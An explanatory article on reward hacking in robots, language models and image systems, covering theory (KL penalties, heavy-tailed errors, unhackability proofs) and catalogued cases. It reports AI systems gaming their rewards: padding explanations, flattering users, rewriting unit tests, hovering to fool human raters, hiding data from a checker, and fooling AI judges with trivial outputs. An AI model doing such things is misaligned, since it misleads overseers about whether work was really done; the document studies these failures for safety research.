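# Reward hacking in robotics, language models and computer vision: what is common and what differs

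## What reward hacking is and where rewards come from in each domain

Reward hacking happens when a machine learning system trained to maximise a score raises it without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Suppose engineers train a simulated robot arm to clear a dinner table. They want the dishes placed unbroken on a rack, but that is hard to compute, so the score counts how many objects have left the table. Wine glasses are hard to grip, and most early attempts fail. Then one attempt happens to sweep everything over the edge and gets the maximum score, so training makes sweeping more common.

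The system being trained is the *policy*, a rule that turns inputs into actions, text or images. Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the *reward*. The reward actually used, such as the count of missing objects, is a *proxy reward* that stands in for the *true objective*, which is what the designers want. Researchers can rarely compute the true objective, so they estimate it with a measure that the training does not use. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true objective falls or the policy bypasses it. A failure that the reward scores as a success is a *false positive*; *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses the term "accepted errors". In *overoptimisation*, more training on a proxy first improves the true objective and then worsens it.

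Some published definitions of reward hacking are broader than others. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) counts it as hacking if there is any situation and action for which the proxy far exceeds the true reward. This seems too broad, since almost any learned scorer overrates something, and the policy may never encounter those cases. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified class of policies that wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect training. Some errors even help, because a low score for a mediocre answer can stop the policy from settling on it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) instead defines hacking by its outcome, in which the agent performs well by the proxy and poorly by the true reward. Under that definition, a faulty reward makes hacking possible,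 but the policy still has to find the fault.

### How training raises a reward

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The policy makes attempts, each attempt earns a reward, and an update makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, gives the example of a home robot that gains reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses reward if it breaks the mug.

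Engineers often add a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the starting policy, to limit overoptimisation. In their survey of language models, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the combined target as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $r$ the proxy reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, usually the one that training starts from. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ grows as the two policies' output probabilities become more different, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the penalty is less effective when the exploit is already close to the starting behaviour, because a small change in the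 policy is enough to reach it.

*PPO* (proximal policy optimisation) is an algorithm that makes these updates in small steps. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update, and usually uses a second network to predict how much reward to expect.

*GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation) does without the second network. It scores several attempts at one input and rewards each relative to the group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, give the formula, here without a small constant that prevents division by zero:

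$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight attempts pass a test, each pass gets an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, whether or not the passes were legitimate. If all eight get the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the policy learns nothing from that input.

### What reward hacking is not

A policy can fail because its reward carries too little information. Dharna and colleagues note that wins in the dungeon game NetHack are so rare that a reward for winning alone gives no usable signal.

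Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, produced both this failure and reward hacking in the same set-up. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so they could compute exactly which reasons mattered. One reward was based only on the allow-or-block verdict. The model already got the verdict right, so the attempts in each group tied, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The true quality of its explanations went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. Another reward measured whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision, with no deduction for irrelevant ones. The model learned to hack this reward by padding its explanations. In one example from late in training, it cited eight features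 when only three decided the outcome. The proxy reward reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667.

Random mistakes in the reward are also a different problem from hacking, because the policy cannot learn to trigger them as it can an error that depends on a keyword. If a checker accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of right ones, purely by chance, the learning signal is multiplied by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. With a tenth of wrong answers accepted and a fifth of right ones rejected, $J$ is 0.7, and the policy still learns in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi report that when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% were flipped.

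In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct but the policy learns the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a platform game in which the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure without changing the reward.

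The quickest way to tell goal misgeneralization from reward hacking is to check the reward at the moment of failure. The table-clearing arm receives full reward while it breaks the glasses. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they paired it with a guide that took a wrong order, it kept following and accumulated negative reward. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes reward hacking to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one, where several goals fit the training data equally well.

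Usage of these terms varies, though. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a faulty reward and a misgeneralised goal can occur together. The distinction is still useful because improving the reward does not fix a policy that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

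Computer vision has a related failure called *shortcut learning*. A classifier trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass may come to rely on the grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. Training adjusts the classifier to match the correct label for each picture, not to maximise a reward, and its answers on the training pictures are right. Langosco and colleagues compare this reliance on unreliable features to goal misgeneralisation, which seems closer to it than reward hacking does. A comparison of reward hacking therefore leaves out many familiar vision failures, but it includes systems trained against a score of their own output. These include image generators and *vision-language models*, which take images or video together with text and answer in text.

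### Where the reward comes from

Designers can write a formula that measures something they expect to correlate with success. They can also use a *reward model*, a trained network that scores outputs, for example from human preferences or from video, or a *checker*, a program that scores by rule, such as a unit test (a short program that runs code and compares the result with the expected one).

The choice depends largely on what a computer can measure. A simulator holds the position of every object, so a formula for a simulated robot is easy to write. In a real kitchen, only camera images are available, so a reward model is attractive. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies one called Robometer, which takes the instruction and eight frames of a robot's attempt and returns a probability of success. Formulas for text are less common, but Arunkumar and colleagues wrote one that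 combines the precision and completeness of the cited reasons and deducts for excess length and a wrong verdict. In vision, Dharna and colleagues discuss CycleGAN, an image translator that must turn an aerial photograph into a map and back. Part of its training score is a formula that compares the reconstructed photograph with the original.

| Source of the reward | Robotics | Language | Vision |
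|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | Forward speed of a simulated walking robot | Precision and completeness of the reasons in an explanation, less deductions | Difference between a photograph and its reconstruction from a map |
| Reward model | Robometer's probability that the robot did as instructed | Score from a network trained on people's choices between two answers | Score from a network trained on people's choices between two generated pictures |
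| Checker | Simulator's signal that the requested drawer is open | Unit tests for a program, or a match with an answer key | Overlap between the model's box around an object and an annotator's box |

The boundaries between the rows are blurry, since box overlap is also a formula. The practical difference is that an engineer can read a formula or a checker line by line and may spot the omission, while a reward model's errors are spread through a network that nobody can read that way.

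Gupta and Joshi collected evidence against relying on checkers to prevent reward hacking, although checkers look like the safest choice and some developers have treated exact matching as unhackable. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. This mostly hinders learning, and it gives a policy less to exploit than accepting wrong answers would.

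### Where the loophole lies

A loophole can lie in the formula, the judge or the environment, and the table-clearing arm could exploit one in each. Sweeping the glasses onto the floor exploits the formula, which leaves out breakage. If a reward model judges camera images instead, the arm might drop a cloth over the dishes, and the model would wrongly score the table as clear. If the simulator handles collisions badly, the arm might push a cup through the tabletop. The cup would be gone, so the count and the reward model's score would both be accurate, and the fault would be in the simulator.

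Pan and colleagues (2022), cited in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), further divide errors in reward formulas into three types. A misweighting error includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative weights. An ontological error measures a different quantity from the intended one, such as visible mess instead of actual mess. A scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time, for example by scoring the table but not the floor.

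People can also misread a scene. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated claw that won human approval by hovering between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. A much simpler output can fool a language model acting as judge, and Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

The domains differ most in their environments. A robot always acts in one. A language model that only writes answers has very little to tamper with, but a coding agent with write access to its own tests has a good deal, and Wang and colleagues class rewriting tests as exploitation of the environment. An image generator's attempt ends when it outputs a picture, so mainly the formula and the judge are left to exploit. The boundary between score and environment is fuzzy, as Dharna and colleagues say of their own division into flawed scores and under-constrained environments,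 because the two together define the task. The distinction matters mainly for repair, because it determines whether to rewrite the score or fix the simulator.

### How researchers detect it

You can't detect a hack from the reward alone, because the reward is high during a hack. You also need an *independent measure*, an estimate of the true objective that is not used in training. According to Wahi, the warning sign is that the average proxy reward rises from one stage of training to the next while the independent measure falls.

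This sign does not appear in every case. An exploit may be present from the start, or it may raise the proxy while quality stays flat. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt used the vocabulary an AI judge preferred. The pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

In robotics, the independent measure is the simulator's internal state or a physical trial. Luo and colleagues read joint positions and contacts from the simulator, which the reward model never receives. They count a success if the middle drawer opens at least 54 mm. They also count *wrong-object failures*, in which the robot performs the requested action on the wrong object, in this case the drawer above. As a control, they repeat the training with the simulator's own completion signal as the reward. They then run policies on a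 physical arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Under the learned reward, successes and wrong-object failures rose together, so someone tracking only the success rate would have seen only improvement.

To measure reward hacking in language models, researchers use hidden tests, which the policy never trains against, or human raters where no test exists. Hidden tests can also wrongly reject correct answers. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, accept 15.30% of the model samples that an extended set rejects, but Gupta and Joshi report that only about half of these samples were wrong on inspection. A hacking rate from such a comparison could therefore be about twice the real one.

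The measure for generated images is usually human judgement, which is slower and less exact than reading a simulator's state. People also miss some flaws. CycleGAN did well at reconstructing a photograph from a map by hiding details of the photograph in the map, in a pattern too faint for people to notice. The map looked normal, so a human rater would have passed it.

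## What theory says about optimising an imperfect reward

Researchers can use an independent measure to detect reward hacking once training has begun. They have also tried to predict, from the reward and the starting policy, what training will do. Most of their results apply to robots, language models and image generators, because the mathematics requires only that the policy give each possible outcome some probability.

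### Rewards that cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions over a set of policies. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ what it earns under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

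Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are *unhackable*, and no switch within the set that raises the proxy can lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth one point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the true rewards are 1 and 2, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a higher proxy score means at least one more counted room is clean. Leaving the kitchen dirty loses at most one point, so the true reward never falls when the proxy score rises, and the proxy is unhackable even though it is incomplete.

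Suppose a robot's true reward is one point each for cleaning the attic and the kitchen, while its proxy reward counts only the attic. The proxy is unhackable if the robot always or never cleans a given room, but not if it can clean a room some of the time, as most trained policies can. A robot that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, scores 0.6 on both rewards. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward. Training on the proxy would favour the first robot.

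Skalse and colleagues prove that, on any set of policies containing an open region, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. An open region is one where any small enough change to a policy gives another policy in the region. The set of all policies that assign probabilities to actions contains such a region. The theorem covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

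This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If you plot policies by these frequencies, each reward has the same slope everywhere. Unless two rewards slope in the same direction, moving in some direction raises one and lowers the other, and an open region of policies leaves room to move that way.

Excluding policies that score poorly on the proxy doesn't help, because the set of policies close to the best proxy score still contains an open region. With a finite list of policies, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two policies on the list behave differently. Skalse and colleagues only partly settle the case of infinite sets without an open region.

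### Why a hackable reward may never be hacked

The definition applies to every pair of policies in the set, even those that training is unlikely to produce. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn little proxy reward and a lot of true reward. This possibility alone makes the dishwashing reward hackable, although no robot will learn to do this while training to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

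A policy usually starts from sensible behaviour and moves a limited distance, so it matters more whether the proxy works near the start. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that a chosen *base policy* encounters. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In one of the paper's simulators, a few autonomous cars help to smooth traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two correlate in ordinary driving, but the correlation breaks down when training optimises speed alone.

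This definition fits practice better, since designers choose rewards with a familiar range of behaviour in mind. It also makes what counts as reward hacking depend on which base policy they pick.

### How training with a KL penalty changes behaviour

The effect of the KL penalty has an exact formula. For one input, let $p_0(y)$ be the starting probability of output $y$ and $p(y)$ its probability after training. Written out as sums over outputs, the penalised target is

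$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one output to another cannot help, so an extra sliver must be worth the same wherever it goes. Differentiating with respect to $p(y)$ gives its worth as $r(y) - \beta\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)} - \beta$. Setting this equal to one constant for all outputs and solving for $p(y)$ gives

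$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

Researchers usually care about kinds of outcome more than single outputs. For an outcome $c$, such as "opened the wrong drawer", the formula implies

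$$\frac{d \log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

As optimisation gets stronger, an outcome becomes more common as long as its average score exceeds the average for all other outputs, even if successful outputs score higher still. Both averages are over the policy's outputs at the current $\beta$.

Take a policy that succeeds 20% of the time. Another 15% of its attempts are failures that look like success, and 65% are plain failures. With $\beta = 0.3$ and these invented scores, the formula gives:

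| Outcome | Score | Share before | $e^{\text{score}/0.3}$ | Share before × $e^{\text{score}/0.3}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.80 | 20% | 14.4 | 2.88 | 48% |
| Look-alike failure | 0.75 | 15% | 12.2 | 1.83 | 31% |
| Plain failure | 0.20 | 65% | 1.9 | 1.27 | 21% |

The reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, and successes more than double. Look-alike failures double too, because the average score at the start is only 0.40 and both outcomes replace plain failures. This may not count as hacking under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, because the policy has improved on its start if the true reward counts only successes, and has got worse only if look-alike failures do enough damage.

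In robotics, the look-alike could be opening the drawer above the requested one, while a plain failure is an arm that never reaches a handle. For a language model, the look-alike could be an answer that flatters the user by agreeing with a mistaken belief. For an image generator, it could be a picture with over-saturated colours that the reward model scores as vivid. The arithmetic is the same in all three domains, and only the starting shares and the scores differ.

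*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derived the rule for flattering answers and confirmed the predicted direction on language models. Luo and colleagues did the same for wrong-object failures in robots.

### What changes the outcome

If you weaken the penalty further in the example, the look-alike's share of attempts eventually falls. It peaks at about 34% when $\beta$ is near 0.17, because the average score has then risen to the look-alike's score of 0.75. At $\beta = 0.02$, successes make up 94% of attempts and look-alikes 6%.

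If the two top scores are swapped, so that the look-alike gets 0.80 and success gets 0.75, the success rate first climbs from 20% to about 47%, then falls to 10% at $\beta = 0.02$, where look-alikes make up the rest. This is overoptimisation, caused by swapping two scores only 0.05 apart. Someone who stopped training early would see much the same improvement with either set of scores. Luo and colleagues treat the two patterns as regimes of one process.

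The result also depends on which outcomes the policy can shift probability between. Suppose all the plain failures come from a slippery gripper that training can't improve, so their share stays at 65%. Training can then shift probability only between successes and look-alikes. Together these have an average reward of 0.78. The look-alike scores below that, so at $\beta = 0.3$ its share shrinks slightly, from 15% to about 14%. Applying the rule therefore requires some knowledge of how the policy fails, as well as how the reward scores each failure.

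When scores vary within an outcome, the average score doesn't always predict whether optimisation will make that outcome more common. Shapira and colleagues show that strong optimisation can increase flattery even if flattering answers score worse on average. Answers are weighted exponentially by score, so a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can receive most of the weight.

Shapira and colleagues also explain how a look-alike gets its score when a reward model learns from people's choices. The usual method, the *Bradley–Terry model*, sets the difference between two answers' scores to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If raters choose a flattering answer over a correct one 60% of the time, the flattering answer scores 0.41 higher. At $\beta = 0.3$, training then multiplies the odds that the policy gives the flattering answer rather than the correct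 one by nearly 4. Training thus turns a mild human bias into a strong one in the policy, even when the reward model is fitted correctly.

Shapira and colleagues use the same formula to calculate the smallest deduction from the reward that stops an unwanted outcome from becoming more common. In the worked example, taking 0.27 off the look-alike's score holds the look-alike at 15%, and success rises to 59% instead of 48%. But applying the deduction requires an automatic detector for look-alikes during training, and that detector becomes part of the reward. Shapira and colleagues warn that the policy may then exploit the detector's errors.

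The formula also shows how a reward can be hackable without being noticeably hacked. Suppose the example includes a rare exploit with a starting probability of one in a million and a perfect score of 1. At $\beta = 0.3$, its share of outputs rises to about five in a million, which nobody would notice. At $\beta = 0.01$, it makes up more than 99.9% of outputs. An exploit with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, because the formula only multiplies starting probabilities.

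### Heavy-tailed errors

With scores that stop at 1, a strong enough penalty keeps the rare exploit rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens if errors have no upper limit. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

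$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for all } t>0$$

"Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy can reach any target reward, however high, while staying within any limit on KL divergence from the starting policy, however small. If the true value is light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), a policy this close to the start can hardly change it. The proxy reward can therefore grow without bound while the true value barely changes. This is *catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

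The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a large threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all errors above $t$ to $1/t$. These outputs now add at least $t \times 1/t = 1$ to the average reward. If their original probability was $q$, the KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1/t}{q}$$

If errors are light-tailed, with $q = e^{-t}$, the KL divergence is about 0.94 at $t = 100$ and 1.00 at $t = 10{,}000$, so moving further into the tail does not reduce it. With a heavy tail such as $q = t^{-3}$, it falls from about 0.08 to 0.002 over the same range. The policy then behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces something with an enormous, undeserved score. The reweighting formula also fails here, because $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$.

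This proves that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think a plain KL penalty would more likely raise the reward and the divergence together, which might still improve true value. They worry more about set-ups that hold the divergence at a fixed target.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for language, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They then searched for word sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have added 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. So these two models don't seem vulnerable, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

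Bounded rewards, such as a unit test's pass or fail, don't have heavy tails. Policies still hack bounded rewards, including Robometer's probability of success, so heavy tails can't be the main explanation for reward hacking in general.

Light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee that stronger optimisation will keep raising true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. Independence is the fragile assumption. In their counterexample, true value follows a standard normal distribution. Mediocre outputs, within one standard deviation of the mean, get random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs get exact scores. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but among outputs scoring above 4, mediocre ones outnumber those whose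 true value is above 4 by more than 500 to one. As selection favours still higher scores, average true value levels off at one standard deviation above the mean, the top of the mediocre range.

A different penalty deals better with rare, extreme errors. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the squared relative change in probability. They apply it to the situations a policy encounters and the actions it takes, rather than to action probabilities alone, and they prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In the heavy-tailed example above, shifting probability to extreme errors produces a chi-squared divergence of about 100 at $t = 100$ and 10,000 at $t = 10{,}000$. This divergence grows as the errors become more extreme, whereas the KL divergence shrank.

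### Why an accurate reward model is not enough

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on a test set. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025), which shows that low prediction error does not guarantee low *regret* after optimisation. Regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best achievable policy.

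A reward model can be accurate on the starting policy's outputs and still be exploited after training. Suppose it scores every output correctly except an exploit that makes up one in a million of those outputs, which it scores 1 instead of 0. Its average error on the starting policy's outputs is one millionth, and a test on 10,000 of them has a 99% chance of missing the exploit. With a weak enough penalty for departing from the starting policy, the trained policy would produce almost nothing but the exploit. The test samples outputs at the frequencies they had before training, and training changes those frequencies.

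An accuracy figure can also hide errors on common outputs. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they compared successes only with wrong-object failures, the figure fell to 53.9%. Plain failures were easy to recognise and made up at least three quarters of all failures, so they largely determined the overall figure.

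Developers could find Robometer's weakness before training by scoring a sample of the starting policy's outputs separately for each kind of failure. This test would miss the one-in-a-million exploit, so they would also have to keep checking during training or limit how far the policy moves from its starting point.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

The results so far concern particular rewards and penalties. In a 2026 survey from Fudan University, Wang and colleagues propose a broader explanation, the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*. People want a system to have many qualities, such as truthfulness, the right tone and safety, and a reward compresses these into a single score. Very different outputs can then get the same score, as when a valid proof and a fabricated one both end in the right answer.

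Wang and colleagues attribute hacking to this compression combined with two other forces. Strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward overrates, because these are often easier to produce than good ones. The policy and the evaluator may also adapt to each other over repeated rounds of training, and settle into shared blind spots. The survey sorts the results into four levels:

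| Level | What the policy exploits | Example in text | Example with images or robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | A surface trait that goes with high scores | Padding an answer | Exaggerated contrast in a picture |
| Representation | A reward that ignores how the policy reached its answer | Invented reasoning that leads to the right answer | Answering a question about a picture without using the picture |
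| Evaluator | A weakness of the particular judge | Formatting that wins an AI judge's approval | A 3D object with several front faces, scored by a judge that sees only flat views |
| Environment | The tests, tools or sensors behind the score | Rewriting a unit test | Exploiting a camera angle |

The levels help sort cases, but they overlap. For example, the survey puts flattery at the feature level when a model inserts phrases of agreement, and at the representation level when it builds an argument around the user's belief.

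This explanation is still a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues go too far when they call hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising compressed rewards. Compression makes hacking possible only if the lost information matters for choices the policy can make. The proxy that ignored the kitchen discarded information about the true reward, but a robot limited to all-or-nothing choices still could not hack it.

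If the compression hypothesis is right, richer rewards should reduce hacking. Researchers could test this by training the same policy equally hard on a single overall score and on separate scores for each aspect, then comparing the results with an independent measure. If hacking were just as common with the separate scores, compression would be the wrong explanation. Researchers would need to measure compression before training, because otherwise anyone could explain a hack afterwards by pointing to whatever the reward left out.

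Luo and colleagues kept the reward model, Robometer, fixed throughout training and the policy still exploited it, so hacking doesn't require the evaluator to adapt. The same reward model led to hacking in only one of three arrangements of blocks. Compression by the reward model was the same in all three, so it can't by itself predict where hacking will appear. The reweighting rule did predict where hacking appeared, because it also uses the starting policy's behaviour.

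Wang and colleagues also suggest that policies move up the four levels as they become more capable. Simple systems that exploit their environment without first learning the surface tricks would be evidence against this. Skalse and colleagues mention one possible case, an evolved electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. The circuit doesn't refute the survey, which is about large models, but it suggests that access to a loophole can matter more than capability.

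### What theory cannot say

None of these results gives a rate of hacking for robots, language models or image generators. Skalse and colleagues show that harmful improvements on a proxy exist, but not how often training finds them. The reweighting rule gives percentages only after someone has measured how often each outcome occurs before optimisation and how the reward scores it. The mathematics gives no reason to expect look-alike failures to be more common in kitchen robots than in chatbots.

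Wang and colleagues expect compression to be worse for images and for agents that act in an environment, because one score has to summarise more information. This is plausible, but they offer no common scale for comparing the information lost in scoring a photograph with that lost in scoring an essay.

Optimisation strength is also hard to compare. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$, so you can't interpret a $\beta$ of 0.3 without knowing the scale of the rewards. KL divergence adds up over every word of an answer or every movement of a robot, so equal totals can result from quite different changes in behaviour.

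The formula also describes a perfect optimiser choosing among outputs the starting policy already produces. Real training only approximates that optimum, and Luo and colleagues note that fine-tuning a whole robot policy also creates new behaviour. The formula multiplies a hack's measured share of the starting policy's outputs, so it cannot estimate how common a hack will become if that hack never appears in the sample.

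## Recorded cases of reward hacking

In most recorded cases of reward hacking, nobody anticipated the hack, and the people running the training discovered it afterwards. Several groups have collected these cases.

### The catalogues

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a list of about 60 examples of specification gaming, the paper's term for reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues compiled the list at DeepMind from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. It includes examples involving evolutionary algorithms, which keep the highest-scoring candidates and vary them at random.

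Lehman and colleagues (2020) collected anecdotes from evolutionary computation and artificial life. *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel by Dharna and colleagues, covers the rest of machine learning. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 are new and 10 come from the public record. Some aren't reward hacking, such as the unexpected strategy that the program AlphaGo used to win at Go.

Dharna and colleagues attribute six anecdotes to flawed scores and six to environments with too few constraints. The classification can depend on how the researchers fixed the problem. In one case, agents learning to command army units in StarCraft II left the area where the simulator let them give orders. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, so the reward went up. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary, so the case is classified as a fault in the environment. If they had instead deducted reward for leaving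 the area, Dharna and colleagues would have attributed it to a flawed score.

The three catalogues overlap a good deal. Lehman and Krakovna both co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, and some stories appear in more than one catalogue, so adding up the totals would count those cases more than once.

### Cases from robots and games

In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated claw to grasp an object, using a reward inferred from human judgements. From time to time, a person compared two video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. The person saw the scene from only one angle, so a claw hovering in front of the camera looked as if it were grasping the object. The policy learned to hover and never learned to handle the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

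Another simulated robot had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the robot wasn't touching the block. The robot turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. If the two blocks are equally tall, the bottom face of an overturned block is as high as that of a stacked one, so both earn the same reward. A better specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

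Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the way. They used the game's score as the reward and assumed that it would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had no lagoon.

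Agents can also exploit simulator bugs to move. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its legs overlapped, which real legs can't do, and the physics engine generated forces that pushed the body along. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to "surf" by climbing onto a box and riding it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground.

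### Cases from language and image models

A team at OpenAI accidentally overoptimised an early GPT language model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The language model learned to steer every story towards a wedding party. The transitions usually made sense, but in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

Paul Christiano, who led the team, suggested that a weak predictor of sentiment is more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding would be the highest-scoring continuation of almost any story. This seems plausible and fits the earlier result that strong optimisation concentrates a policy on its highest-scoring outputs. But it is an explanation after the fact, and the people who described the behaviour had tested only prompts from a fiction dataset.

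The image case is CycleGAN, the translator that hid details of an aerial photograph in the map it produced. In one example, the photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as a flat grey patch, yet the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places. One network made the map from the photograph, and another turned the map back into a photograph. Both were trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so they could learn to encode and recover details hidden in the map. A separate network checked whether the map looked real, but the hidden signal was faint enough to pass this check.

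CycleGAN's training directly adjusts the networks to reduce a measured error instead of using trial and error. The case is weak evidence about newer image generators that learn from human preferences, because these generators have a different kind of score to exploit.

### Which domains the catalogues cover

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public copy of the DeepMind list, has 51 entries in the alphabetical run from "Aircraft landing" to "Running gaits". Sorting these and the 26 anecdotes by what the system was doing gives rough counts:

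| Domain | *Specification Gaming Examples*, A to R | Dharna and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robots, simulated creatures and vehicles | 21 | 3 |
| Games | 19 | 12 |
| Language models | 0 | 7 |
| Image generators and classifiers | 2 | 1 |
| Other, such as circuits and artificial life | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 51 | 26 |

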